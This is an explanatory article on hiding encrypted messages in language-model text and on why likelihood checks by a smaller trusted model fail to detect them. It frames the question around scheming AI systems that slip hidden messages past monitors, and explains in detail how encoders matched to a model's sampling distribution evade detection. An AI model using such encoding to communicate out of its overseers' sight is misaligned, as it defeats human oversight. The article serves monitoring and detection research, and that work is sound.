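# Hiding information where a smaller language model is uncertain or miscalibrated

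## Checking a text with a smaller model's probabilities

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph, a recording or a piece of writing, so that only the intended reader knows it is there. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have made writing a convenient place to hide messages, because they produce fluent text on any subject and a hidden message can steer their choice of words. One way to look for such messages is to run the text through an older, smaller language model and examine the probability it assigns to each word. This check takes little compute and has a long history. It works only if hiding a message makes the words less probable, which may not happen in text from a modern language model.

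### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000 of them, comes next. These probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a text, the program looks up the probability the model gave to each token that appears in it. The smaller model used for scoring is the reference model, and q denotes its distribution.

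Here is a short sentence with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability under q | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| train | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| was | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| late | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| again | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| . | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Probabilities multiply along a text, so surprisals add. This sentence has a total surprisal of 21 bits, so its probability is 1 in 2²¹, or about one in two million. Its log-likelihood is the same total with the sign reversed, −21.

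Every extra token lowers the likelihood, so comparing texts of different lengths calls for an average. Here it is 3.5 bits per token. Perplexity is two to the power of that average:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 q(w_1,\dots,w_n)}$$

For the example it comes to about 11.3, as if the model were choosing among eleven equally likely tokens at each step. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) credit the measure to work on speech recognition by Fred Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. Averaging does not fully remove the effect of length. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) point out that models usually give the first few tokens of a text lower probabilities. Short texts score worse for that reason alone.

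Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens possible at a position, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which token occurred, as surprisal does. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of two bits. Entropy is much lower when one token is almost certain. Norelli and Bronstein give the example of a sentence about the Gallic wars that stops after "Gaius Julius", where Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95%. If "Caesar" had exactly 95% and one other word had the remaining 5%, the entropy would be 0.29 bits, and the other word would stand out with a surprisal of 4.3 bits. That surprisal would be unremarkable at a position where twenty words were equally likely, because every one of them would have it.

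### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of steganography comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two prisoners planning an escape while a warden sees every message between them. According to Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, the warden puts them in solitary confinement as soon as he learns of a plan, or of any scrambled communication in which he suspects one. A cipher alone therefore doesn't help, and the prisoners have to write letters that look ordinary. According to Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Simmons had in mind the sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place in each other's nuclear facilities. Each side needed to know that the other's equipment could not smuggle out more information than the treaty allowed.

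Steganography hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. This matters when being seen to send secret messages is itself damaging, as in Anderson's example of a soldier exchanging enciphered messages with a hostile government. The hidden message is called the payload and is measured in bits. Text without a payload is cover text, and text with one is stegotext. A checker, who plays the role of the warden, has to tell the two apart and can err by missing a stegotext or by accusing an innocent text. Böhme considers a hiding method broken once a checker can do better than random guessing, though formal definitions of security state the requirement more precisely.

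Senders normally combine the two techniques by encrypting the payload before hiding it. In the simplest cipher, the sender and recipient share a secret list of fair coin flips, and the sender reverses each bit of the message wherever the list has heads. Each resulting bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the original bit was, and is independent of its neighbours. Practical ciphers stretch a short key into a long list that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from coin flips. A checker therefore cannot look for traces of English, or of anything else, in the payload, and can only look for changes in the statistical patterns of the text that carries it.

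Two more symbols describe those habits. The capable model is the stronger model whose text is under suspicion; p is the distribution of its text when it hides nothing, and s is the distribution when a payload is present. Suppose that, where either word would do, its ordinary text has "begin" three times in four and "start" once in four. If encrypted bits make the choice, each word turns up half the time. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) gives the average evidence that one such choice provides:

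$$D(s\,\|\,p) = \sum_x s(x)\,\log_2\frac{s(x)}{p(x)}$$

With these numbers, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Fifty independent choices supply about 10.4 bits, or a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,300 to 1 in favour of a payload. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. A checker needs both p and s to collect all of this evidence, but one with only a reference model has q instead.

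### Why use a smaller model

Strong models are capable checkers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. But the monitor may be no more trustworthy than the agent it reviews. A monitor that is scheming, meaning that it pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, could let a hidden message through or be the message's recipient.

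An older model avoids some of this because people have had longer to study it and because it is less capable. The AI safety group Redwood Research says the easiest way to be sure that an AI is not scheming is to note that it is too dumb to pull it off. In this literature, *trusted* mostly means weak. Strong evidence about a model's long-term goals is very hard to find, and *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* concedes that the case for trusting a model usually rests on its inability to scheme well. Some proposals against steganography already use weak models. In one countermeasure from *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, trusted, less capable models paraphrase a stronger model's output before other copies of the stronger model read it.

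Scoring text by likelihood requires even less of the weak model, which does not have to understand the text or judge anyone's intentions. The argument is roughly that this model is too weak to hide messages, so its own text is harmless, and any text it gives a high probability is one it could easily have written, so that text is probably harmless too. Related reasoning lies behind proposals, such as *To limit impact limit KL divergence*, to keep an agent's token probabilities close to those of a harmless model, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) finds that their guarantees are weaker than they look.

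The last step of the inference is doubtful. A sentence that a weak model could have written by chance may still carry a payload if another model selected it to encode one. For example, the weak model assigns "The train was late again" the same likelihood whether or not "late" encodes a 1.

The limits that make the reference model safe to trust also restrict how well it can predict text, and the gap between it and the capable model keeps growing. Other kinds of monitoring already show signs of becoming less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity in a base model to better reasoning without written steps, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to recognise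 when a model conceals knowledge. The classifiers beat human evaluators on smaller models but did no better than chance on every model above 70 billion parameters. Neither result measures hidden payloads, but both make it risky to assume that a check which works on one generation of models will work on the next.

### Where the assumption came from

The likelihood check rests on the assumption that hidden content must look improbable. When researchers first built such checks, experience supported it.

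In the mid-1990s Mark Chapman and George Davida wrote NICETEXT, a program that turns encrypted data into something resembling English. Governments were then restricting cryptography, and a stream of random-looking bytes could arouse suspicion. The program uses a dictionary that sorts words into types and a template that fixes the order of the types. The encrypted bits determine which word of each type is used. Their paper *Hiding the Hidden* gives a toy example with two male names, "ned" for 0 and "tom" for 1, and two female names, "jody" for 0 and "tracy" for 1. With the template male, female, male, the bits 011 become "ned tracy tom". The full version had more than 200,000 words in over 6,000 types. Its imitation of Shakespeare includes the line "I will run no chase wrinkle." Chapman and Davida did not expect the output to fool everyone. They suggested that, as an alibi, the sender could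 claim to find it romantic to send a mate a five-thousand-page computer-generated love poem every day.

In *Linguistic steganography detection based on perplexity*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2008) built a detector for NICETEXT's output. It distinguished generated text from normal text with more than 99% accuracy when the text was longer than 400 bytes (about seventy English words), and with more than 85% accuracy on single sentences.

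A small calculation shows why this was easy. Suppose a type has 32 words, and in some context one of them has probability 1/2 while the other 31 share the rest equally. Natural writing that follows those probabilities has an average surprisal of about 3.5 bits. If the payload selects all 32 words equally often, the average rises to 5.8. The excess of 2.3 bits per word adds up to about 160 bits over seventy words, far more than one would expect from ordinary variation in style. Over a ten-word sentence the excess is only 23 bits, and an unusual but innocent sentence can come closer to that. NICETEXT's template kept the grammar roughly in order but ignored which words go together, which a language model's probabilities reflect.

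Stegotext was harder to detect when its generator took even a little account of context. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography*, a 2011 survey by Nechta and Fionov, lists detection accuracies for 400-byte texts: 99.61% for NICETEXT, 99.98% for a similar program called TEXTO, and 84.42% for a Markov chain, which picks each word according to the words just before it. In *Linguistic steganography detection algorithm using statistical language model*, Meng, Hang and colleagues (2009) tested a detector on all three generators. It reached 93.9% accuracy on 2K segments and 96.3% on 5K segments, which was lower than the 2008 detector's accuracy on much shorter NICETEXT passages.

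These accuracies would not carry over directly to real traffic, where nearly every text has no hidden message. If one text in ten thousand had one and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. Still, the direction of the effect was clear enough that Nechta and Fionov stated as a known fact that embedding a message breaks a text's statistical structure and increases its entropy.

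### When language models write the cover text

Newer methods replace the template and word list with a language model's next-token probabilities, and the payload determines which token is chosen. Suppose four tokens are possible, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Huffman coding, a standard data compression technique, gives them the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. If the payload bits are random, they begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each. Each token is therefore chosen exactly as often as in ordinary sampling, so s equals p at this position. Real probabilities are rarely exact powers of 1/2, and the mismatch leaves traces whose size depends on the coding method.

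Perplexity remained useful for a while. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) reports that perplexity rose as the program hid more bits per word. In *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021), Yi, Wu and colleagues compared 1,000 film reviews with stegotexts from a small neural network trained on such reviews. A simple threshold on perplexity, measured with that same network, separated most of the stegotexts from the real reviews. A checker would not normally have the sender's network, so Yi and colleagues also tried a different one. It showed no difference between the two kinds of text when its settings were random, but a marked difference after training on 10,000 ordinary reviews. They then trained classifiers in a similar way, first on ordinary text and then on labelled examples. Accuracy averaged about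 90% on tweets and 95% on film reviews, for texts only ten to twenty words long.

The gap narrows with a larger model. Norelli and Bronstein used Llama 3 8B to score the probability of 1,000 Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens, and of 300 stegotexts that hid three of those posts. All the stegotexts fell within the range of the real posts. On average they were less probable than the posts they hid, and the same was true under a different model with 3.8 billion parameters. A checker who has both a stegotext and its original can therefore usually tell which is which, but one who has only a single text can compare it only with the wide range of real posts.

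Text with hidden information can also be more probable than natural text. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) compared natural sentences with the output of three coding methods. Arithmetic coding, which can follow a model's probabilities more closely than Huffman coding, produced text with nearly natural statistics, and a third method gave somewhat higher perplexity. The Huffman-coded text had lower perplexity than the natural sentences, so a checker who looked only for improbable text would have rated it the least suspicious of all.

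Evaluations of hiding methods nevertheless go on treating low perplexity as a sign of safety. *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model* (2024) scores its stegotexts with GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) states outright that a lower value reduces the risk of detection. The 2018 paper on Markov models went further and described perplexity as a measure of the difference between the generated text and the training text. That is only partly right. For text from s, the average surprisal under the reference model is a sum:

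$$\text{average surprisal under } q = H(s) + D(s\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, H(s), is the entropy of the stegotext's own distribution, and only the second measures its distance from q. The check assumes that the sum is larger for s than for p. Suppose p and q agree on the probabilities of the four tokens above. Ordinary text then has an average surprisal of 1.75 bits at that position. If the encoder uses one payload bit to choose between the two likeliest tokens and never uses the others, the distance from q rises from zero to 0.5 bits, but the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 1, so the average surprisal drops to 1.5. The text carries a hidden bit at every such position, and its token distribution has changed enough for a checker who knew p and s to notice, but its perplexity is lower than that of ordinary text.

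## Three meanings of an unchanged likelihood

In the four-word example, an encoder that chose evenly between the two most likely words lowered the average surprisal from 1.75 bits to 1.5. If it instead uses the most likely word a quarter of the time and the second most likely three quarters of the time, the average is exactly 1.75 again, although the other two words still never appear. Saying that the payload leaves the likelihood unchanged can mean three things, which differ in what a checker can still find.

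An unchanged likelihood could mean that every text keeps its score. The payload then replaces the text the sender would have written with one of exactly the same probability under q, so it only moves texts within a level set, which is a set of texts with the same probability. It could mean only that stegotexts and cover texts have the same average score, even though individual scores change. Or it could mean that the scores have the same distribution, so that each possible score occurs as often in stegotexts as in cover texts.

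If every text keeps its score, the distribution of scores stays the same, and so does the average. Neither implication holds in reverse. Even if the distributions of scores are identical, s can differ from p, because unrelated texts can have the same score.

### Why the average can stay the same

Let x stand for a word at one position, or for a whole text. The payload changes the average surprisal by

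$$\Delta=\sum_x s(x)\,[-\log_2 q(x)]-\sum_x p(x)\,[-\log_2 q(x)]=\sum_x \bigl(s(x)-p(x)\bigr)\,\bigl(-\log_2 q(x)\bigr)$$

The probabilities in s add up to one, and so do those in p, so the differences s(x) − p(x) add up to zero. Suppose that q is the same for every x where s and p differ. The surprisal is then constant over those x, so its average is the same under both distributions, however different s and p are. For example, suppose a thousand texts all have the same probability under q, and the capable model ordinarily writes only the first five hundred but writes only the others when there is a payload. The average surprisal would be identical in both cases, but anyone who knew this pattern could identify a stegotext with certainty from a single example.

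Surprisals are rarely exactly equal in practice, but nearly equal ones work almost as well. The average surprisal changes by at most the share of probability that the payload moves between words, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest surprisals among those words. For example, if the payload moves a fifth of the probability among words whose surprisals lie within 0.1 bits of each other, the average changes by at most 0.02 bits.

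The average can also stay put when the surprisals are quite different, because increases and decreases cancel. The four words have surprisals of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The encoder that uses the first two words in the proportions 1/4 and 3/4 changes their probabilities by −1/4, +1/2, −1/8 and −1/8, which gives

$$-0.25+1-0.375-0.375=0$$

It uses the most predictable word less often, which raises the average, and drops the two least predictable words, which lowers it by the same amount. The text's entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 0.81 and its divergence from q rises from zero to 0.94, so their sum stays at 1.75.

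For running text, x has to be the whole text. Two words may be equally likely at their own position and still lead to different continuations, or make the same continuation more or less probable. Swapping one for the other can therefore change the likelihood of the next sentence, even though the likelihood at the swapped position stays the same.

### What the other scores reveal

A checker who looks beyond the average surprisal can easily detect this encoder from the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example's ordinary text, half the words lie 0.75 bits below the mean, a quarter lie 0.25 above it and a quarter lie 1.25 above it, so the variance is 0.69. The encoder's words lie either 0.75 below or 0.25 above, which lowers the variance to 0.19. Over a hundred independent positions of this kind, the variance in ordinary text would usually be between about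 0.58 and 0.80.

The following table compares this encoder with two others, taking p equal to q.

| Text | Probabilities of the four words | Average surprisal | Variance | D(s‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Even choice between two words | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Uneven choice between two words | 1/4, 3/4, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
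| Fourth word replaced by the third | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

In the last row, surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits occur exactly as often as in ordinary text, so no calculation on these scores can distinguish the two. But a checker who counted words would notice that one of them was missing, which has a chance of about one in 630,000 in a hundred ordinary positions. In general, the distribution of scores stays the same whenever s and p give the same total probability to each level set, however they divide it within the set.

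A change in an individual text's score matters only to a checker who can compare the text with something, such as an earlier draft. An encoder could raise the surprisal of some texts and lower that of others so that the overall distribution stayed the same, but someone with both versions would see the changes. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), which describes a method for hiding messages in generated text, uses a paired measure. It takes the absolute difference in GPT-2 perplexity between each stegotext and a reference text, divides it by the reference's perplexity, then averages the results. If one text's perplexity is 20% above its reference and another's is 20% below, the measure gives 20%, whereas averaging the signed differences would give zero.

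Other kinds of detector have caught real stegotexts whose average perplexity nearly matched that of natural text. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, film-review sentences made with a coding method called adaptive dynamic grouping had an average perplexity of 256, compared with 254 for natural ones. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on labelled examples still distinguished the two with 89% accuracy. However, people wrote the natural sentences and GPT-2 generated the stegotexts, so some of that accuracy may reflect differences between human and machine writing rather than the hidden payloads.

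### Perfect security

A guarantee against every possible detector has to concern the texts themselves. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the checker's task as a statistical test between two explanations of a message, and called a hiding method ε-secure if

$$D(p\,\|\,s)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}\le\varepsilon$$

The order of p and s is now reversed, so the quantity is the average evidence, over ordinary texts, that a text contains no hidden message. The method is perfectly secure when this quantity is zero, which requires s to equal p. The definition assumes a checker who knows both distributions and everything about the method except the secret key.

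Let α be the probability of accusing an innocent text and β the probability of missing a stegotext. For any decision rule,

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\le\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.1 and the checker never accuses an innocent text, the inequality reduces to β ≥ 2^(−ε), so the checker must miss at least 93% of stegotexts. A checker that falsely accuses one innocent text in twenty can catch at most about 17% of stegotexts. With perfect security, the checker can do no better than guessing without reading the text.

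The proof uses the fact that processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two possible sources. Judging a text "innocent" or "guilty" is a form of processing, so the distributions of verdicts for the two sources can diverge by no more than the distributions of texts do.

The score from a reference model is another. If s and p are close, the distributions of their scores must be too, whatever reference model the checker uses. But s and p can be arbitrarily far apart even when their score distributions are close. In the last row of the table, the divergence between the score distributions is zero, while Cachin's divergence between the texts is infinite, because a single appearance of the fourth word proves that a text has no hidden message.

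The best possible test compares log p(x)/s(x) with a threshold, by a theorem of Neyman and Pearson that Cachin uses. A checker who has only q uses log q(x) instead, which may be unrelated to this ratio. The same caution applies to other substitutes for p and s. For example, *TI-StegoAlign* reports a KL divergence, but estimates it from averaged neural network outputs and approximates their distributions with bell curves, so a low value does not limit what a checker could find in the text itself.

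Small divergences also add up across texts. If a sender transmits n independent texts, each with a divergence of ε bits, and the checker fixes a maximum rate of false accusations, the lowest achievable miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−nε). At 0.1 bits per text, it is about one in a thousand after a hundred texts.

For long sequences, Cachin divides the divergence by the length. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, object that this can make an insecure method look secure. For example, if the total divergence in bits equals the square root of the number of tokens, the average per token shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, but ten thousand tokens still provide a hundred bits of evidence. Wang and Moulin therefore require the distributions of whole sequences to match exactly.

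Wang and Moulin also distinguish this from the much weaker requirement that each symbol appear with the right frequency. A record of coin tosses that strictly alternates between heads and tails has the right number of each, but nobody would think it was random. Its likelihood doesn't reveal the pattern either, because under a fair-coin model every record of a hundred tosses has a surprisal of exactly 100 bits, which puts them all in a single level set.

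All these results depend on knowing what ordinary text looks like. Cachin points out that a message encrypted with truly random key bits is perfectly secure if ordinary messages are random bits, but that no warden would let the prisoners send random bits. A remark about rain may be common in letters but still stand out on a dry day, so Cachin's fuller definition compares p and s given outside information that everyone has, such as the news or the local weather. For a chatbot, that information includes the prompt.

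Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, separate the two sources of error using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between a channel's normal text and the stegotext is at most the distance from normal text to the sender's language model plus the distance that the encoding adds. Their guarantee covers only the second distance, so the payload may be as hard to detect as the model's own text, but no harder. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) still frames the problem this way. When the normal text is the capable model's own output and the encoder can use that model's exact probabilities, the first distance is zero, and only the encoding can make the payload detectable.

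The encoding may still add a good deal of divergence. Dai and Cai found that Huffman coding produced an average divergence of 0.12 bits per token across 2,000 next-token distributions from a small version of GPT-2. At that rate, a hundred-token text accumulates 12 bits, and Cachin's bound would then allow a checker that makes no false accusations to miss as few as one stegotext in four thousand.

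### When text is too probable

A language model does not usually write its most probable text. In the four-word example, the most probable sequence of a hundred words repeats the likeliest word a hundred times, with a total surprisal of 100 bits. Ordinary text averages 175 bits with a standard deviation of 8.3, so this sequence is nine standard deviations below the mean. Every other sequence is less probable, but there are so many that the model almost always writes one of them. Text from the encoder that chooses evenly between two words averages 150 bits, three standard deviations below the mean for ordinary text.

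In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a general version of this for language models. As a model's generated text gets longer, its average surprisal under that model approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along the text. Texts for which these two averages are close form the model's typical set, which contains almost all long texts the model generates but only a vanishing fraction of all grammatical texts. A text outside the set is under-typical if its surprisal is too high and over-typical if it is too low. In their experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprisal of each model's own text stayed within two standard deviations of the expected value.

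Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were over-typical under Llama, which had evidently memorised them. The average entropy for the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token, and its average surprisal was several standard deviations below that. Llama would still be very unlikely to produce the excerpt by chance, because even if it chose the right token 99% of the time, it would probably depart from the book after about a hundred tokens.

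A two-sided test therefore flags a text if its surprisal is too far from the expected value in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{\text{observed surprisal}-\text{expected surprisal}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right|>\text{threshold}$$

The checker has to measure the normal range of surprisal on texts from the capable model that are certain to be innocent, rather than use the reference model's own entropy as the expected value. For ordinary text from p, the average surprisal under q is H(p) + D(p‖q), which can be higher or lower than H(q). Mudireddy and colleagues found that an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both lay several standard deviations above what Llama's entropies predicted, although neither had a known payload. Quotations still need separate treatment, since a memorised passage from *Alice* would look too probable even without a payload.

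Image models provide the clearest measurements of how such tests perform. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) studied a model trained on small photographs of things like frogs and ships. The model gives higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its training photographs, so a checker who looked only for low likelihoods would let the house numbers through. Their two-sided test set its threshold on photographs kept out of the training data. It flagged 42% of pairs of house-number pictures and all groups of ten, with false alarms in about 1% of cases.

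Nalisnick and colleagues also compared this test, which uses only the average score, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of scores. On one difficult pair of image collections, with groups of 25, the average test flagged 74% of the foreign groups and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 89%. Neither test helped when the two distributions coincided. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters, which were not designed to evade detection, almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing. Both tests flagged only about 1% of the letter groups, a smaller share than they wrongly flagged among clothing groups. A test that used features of the images as well as their likelihoods flagged every group of ten.

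Detectors that examine the text itself give further reason to distrust very probable stegotext. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, seven older types of classifier were 77 to 82% accurate at identifying the Huffman-coded film-review sentences, which had less than half the perplexity of natural ones. They were only about 67 to 74% accurate on the two methods whose perplexity was close to natural.

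### Fluency and concealment

The belief that low perplexity means good concealment has led to an apparent paradox called the Psic effect (perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict). As a method hides more bits per word, the perplexity of its text rises, which should mean worse text, but the text's statistical distance from natural text falls. Later work traces the effect to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VAE-Stega*, which generates stegotext with a neural network called a variational autoencoder. *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) summarises the effect as an inverse relationship between hiding from people and hiding from statistical tests.

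Lin, Luo and colleagues measured the effect again on film reviews in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024). They estimated the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. When VAE-Stega went from 2.0 to 3.2 bits per word, its perplexity rose from 9.7 to 16.3 and the divergence fell from 0.345 to 0.300. For an older method based on a recurrent neural network, perplexity also rose, from 10.2 to 17.0, and the divergence fell from 0.303 to 0.227. But for their own method, perplexity rose from 8.8 to 45.0 and the divergence increased slightly, from 0.179 to 0.186.

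Much of the paradox disappears if the low-perplexity text was too probable to begin with, because adding surprisal then brings it closer to ordinary text. In the four-word example, when the encoder switches from choosing evenly between two words to using all four in their natural proportions, it hides more information, the average surprisal rises from 1.5 bits to 1.75, and the divergence from ordinary text falls from 0.5 bits to zero. If it instead uses all four words equally often, the surprisal rises past the ordinary level to 2.25 bits, and the divergence increases again to 0.25 bits.

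Low perplexity also does not guarantee that people will find a text fluent. Lin and colleagues print a sample of VAE-Stega's output that contains the words "the music and the music, the music, music of all the actors". Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, but a human reader would notice it at once. Three classifiers also recognised VAE-Stega's text with about 95 to 96% accuracy.

Lin and colleagues instead take the effect to mean that machines have more trouble detecting stegotext as it becomes more chaotic. They report that some methods that produced very poor text reduced classifiers almost to the 50% accuracy of guessing. This is evidence only about those classifiers, because if people can see that the stegotext is worse than ordinary text, then s differs from p, and a checker who uses whatever the people noticed can detect it. When s equals p, neither people nor machines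 have any difference to find, so fooling one does not conflict with fooling the other.

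## Positions where many words are about equally likely

A sender can hide a message in a language model's text without changing the text's distribution, because the text is partly random. A program that samples from the model uses random numbers to choose words, and the message can replace those numbers.

### Message bits in place of random bits

*A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how sampling usually works. The program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so a token with probability 1/4 occupies a quarter of the line. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains that number. When four words are equally likely, the first two binary digits of the number determine which word is output, and those digits are as random as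 two coin flips.

If the sender instead chooses the word using two bits of an encrypted payload, each word still turns up a quarter of the time, because nobody without the key can tell encrypted bits from coin flips. A recipient with the key and the same model can recover the two bits from the word. The word's surprisal under the model is two bits either way. Since s equals p, the average surprisal under any other reference model also stays the same.

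The principle also works when the probabilities are unequal. A word with probability 0.97 is assigned a stretch of that length between 0 and 1, and a number in that range lands in the stretch 97% of the time, whether its digits come from coin flips or from an encrypted message. But a likely word narrows down the number only slightly, so the recipient learns less of the message from it.

Provably secure schemes build on this substitution. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) uses the standard definition, a computational version of perfect security. A checker who knows everything except the key can request text from a source that is either the encoder or the plain model. The scheme is secure if no efficient checker can tell which source it is with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. In the proof, truly random numbers replace the ones that the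 encoder derives from its key, which makes each token an ordinary draw from the model, whatever the message. Anyone who could recognise the stegotext could therefore also tell the key's numbers from truly random ones, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

The security proof requires the encoder to pick each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities dictate. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* gives an example in which a 16-bit message is one of 65,536 whole numbers. A token with a probability of 0.65 should correspond to 42,598.4 of them, but it gets 42,599, so the encoder picks it slightly too often. Using the same message digits to choose several tokens in a row can also leave a pattern. The simple version of the scheme had an average divergence of about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token on GPT-2, but it has no proof of security. The improved version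 mixes in fresh numbers from the key at every token, which brings the divergence to zero.

### The cost of forcing a bit

A cruder encoder hides one payload bit in every two-way choice, with one word standing for 0 and the other for 1. Random bits then select each word half the time, whatever its natural probability. The more uneven the choice was, the more this raises the average surprisal. The average is again H(s) + D(s‖q), because log q equals log s minus log(s/q), and here H(s) is always 1 bit. In the table, p equals q, so the average surprisal of ordinary text is its entropy.

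| Natural probabilities | Ordinary average | Average with a forced bit | Increase | D(s‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.19 | 2.55 | 2.36 | 1.55 |

If the likelier word has probability a, the increase is

$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\log_2\frac{a}{1-a}$$

When two words are almost equally likely, this increase grows with the square of the imbalance between them. Changing their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45 halves the imbalance and cuts the increase to a quarter, about 0.014 bits. A forced bit can therefore cause almost no increase even when the words aren't exactly equally likely.

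A hundred forced bits at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 raise a text's total surprisal by about 6 bits. That rise would not stand out in the earlier four-word example, where the total surprisal of ordinary hundred-word texts had a standard deviation of 8.3 bits. Even a checker who knew both p and s would get only 2.9 bits of evidence, or odds of less than 8 to 1. At 0.97 and 0.03, just ten forced bits would give the same checker 15.5 bits, or odds of about 47,000 to 1, because the rare word would appear in about five of the ten positions instead of one in thirty-three.

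The range-coding paper illustrates the problem with a position where the token "coli" is almost certain to come next. Huffman coding gives "coli" the one-bit code 0, so it appears only half the time when the payload bits are random. The rest of the time, the text continues with something hardly anyone would write there.

*Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* attributes the poor quality of early generators' text to their giving every candidate word a code of the same length. Its example lists eight words that might follow "I": have, am, will, was, would, bought, got and can. If all eight were equally likely, three payload bits could choose among them without changing how often each word appears. If their probabilities instead fell by half each time, from 1/2 down to 1/128, with the last two equal, choosing among them with three-bit codes would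 raise the average surprisal from 1.98 bits to 4.38.

A position can have high entropy even when its tokens are far from equally likely. Jiang and colleagues try to protect the text by hiding bits only where entropy is high and sampling normally elsewhere. In their main setting, the encoder takes the eight most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and hides three bits if the entropy is at least 1.8 bits out of a possible 3. Probabilities that halve from each token to the next pass this test, even though forcing three bits there adds 2.4 bits of surprisal. Jiang and colleagues report about three times the payload of mainstream methods, with text of comparable quality. Some of that payload exceeds what the model's own randomness could carry.

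### Entropy limits the payload

The recipient must be able to tell payloads apart, so each payload needs a different text. On average, a text therefore cannot convey more information than its entropy. According to *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025), a secure system samples perfectly from the model's distribution, so its average payload is at most that distribution's entropy.

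The amount of information a message can hide is limited by the entropy of the visible text, which can be lower than the entropy of the tokens. For example, a model may be able to write "anything" as one token or as "any" followed by "thing". The choice between them adds to the token entropy, but a recipient who sees only the letters can't tell which one the model chose.

At a position with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy bound is 0.19 bits. A secure encoder needs about five such positions per payload bit but adds no surprisal, whereas forcing the bit into one position adds 2.36 bits of surprisal. Many schemes fall well short of the bound at such positions because they must decode the payload from each token separately. Discop can carry no more than the surprisal of the likeliest token, which is 0.04 bits here. Meteor's guaranteed payload is half the entropy minus half a bit, so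 it guarantees nothing when the entropy is below one bit. Pang and Bai instead let the recipient keep a list of possible messages and narrow it down as more tokens arrive. Their scheme used between 98% and 99% of the available information on three models, so the entropy bound can now nearly be reached in practice.

### Why tuned models leave little room

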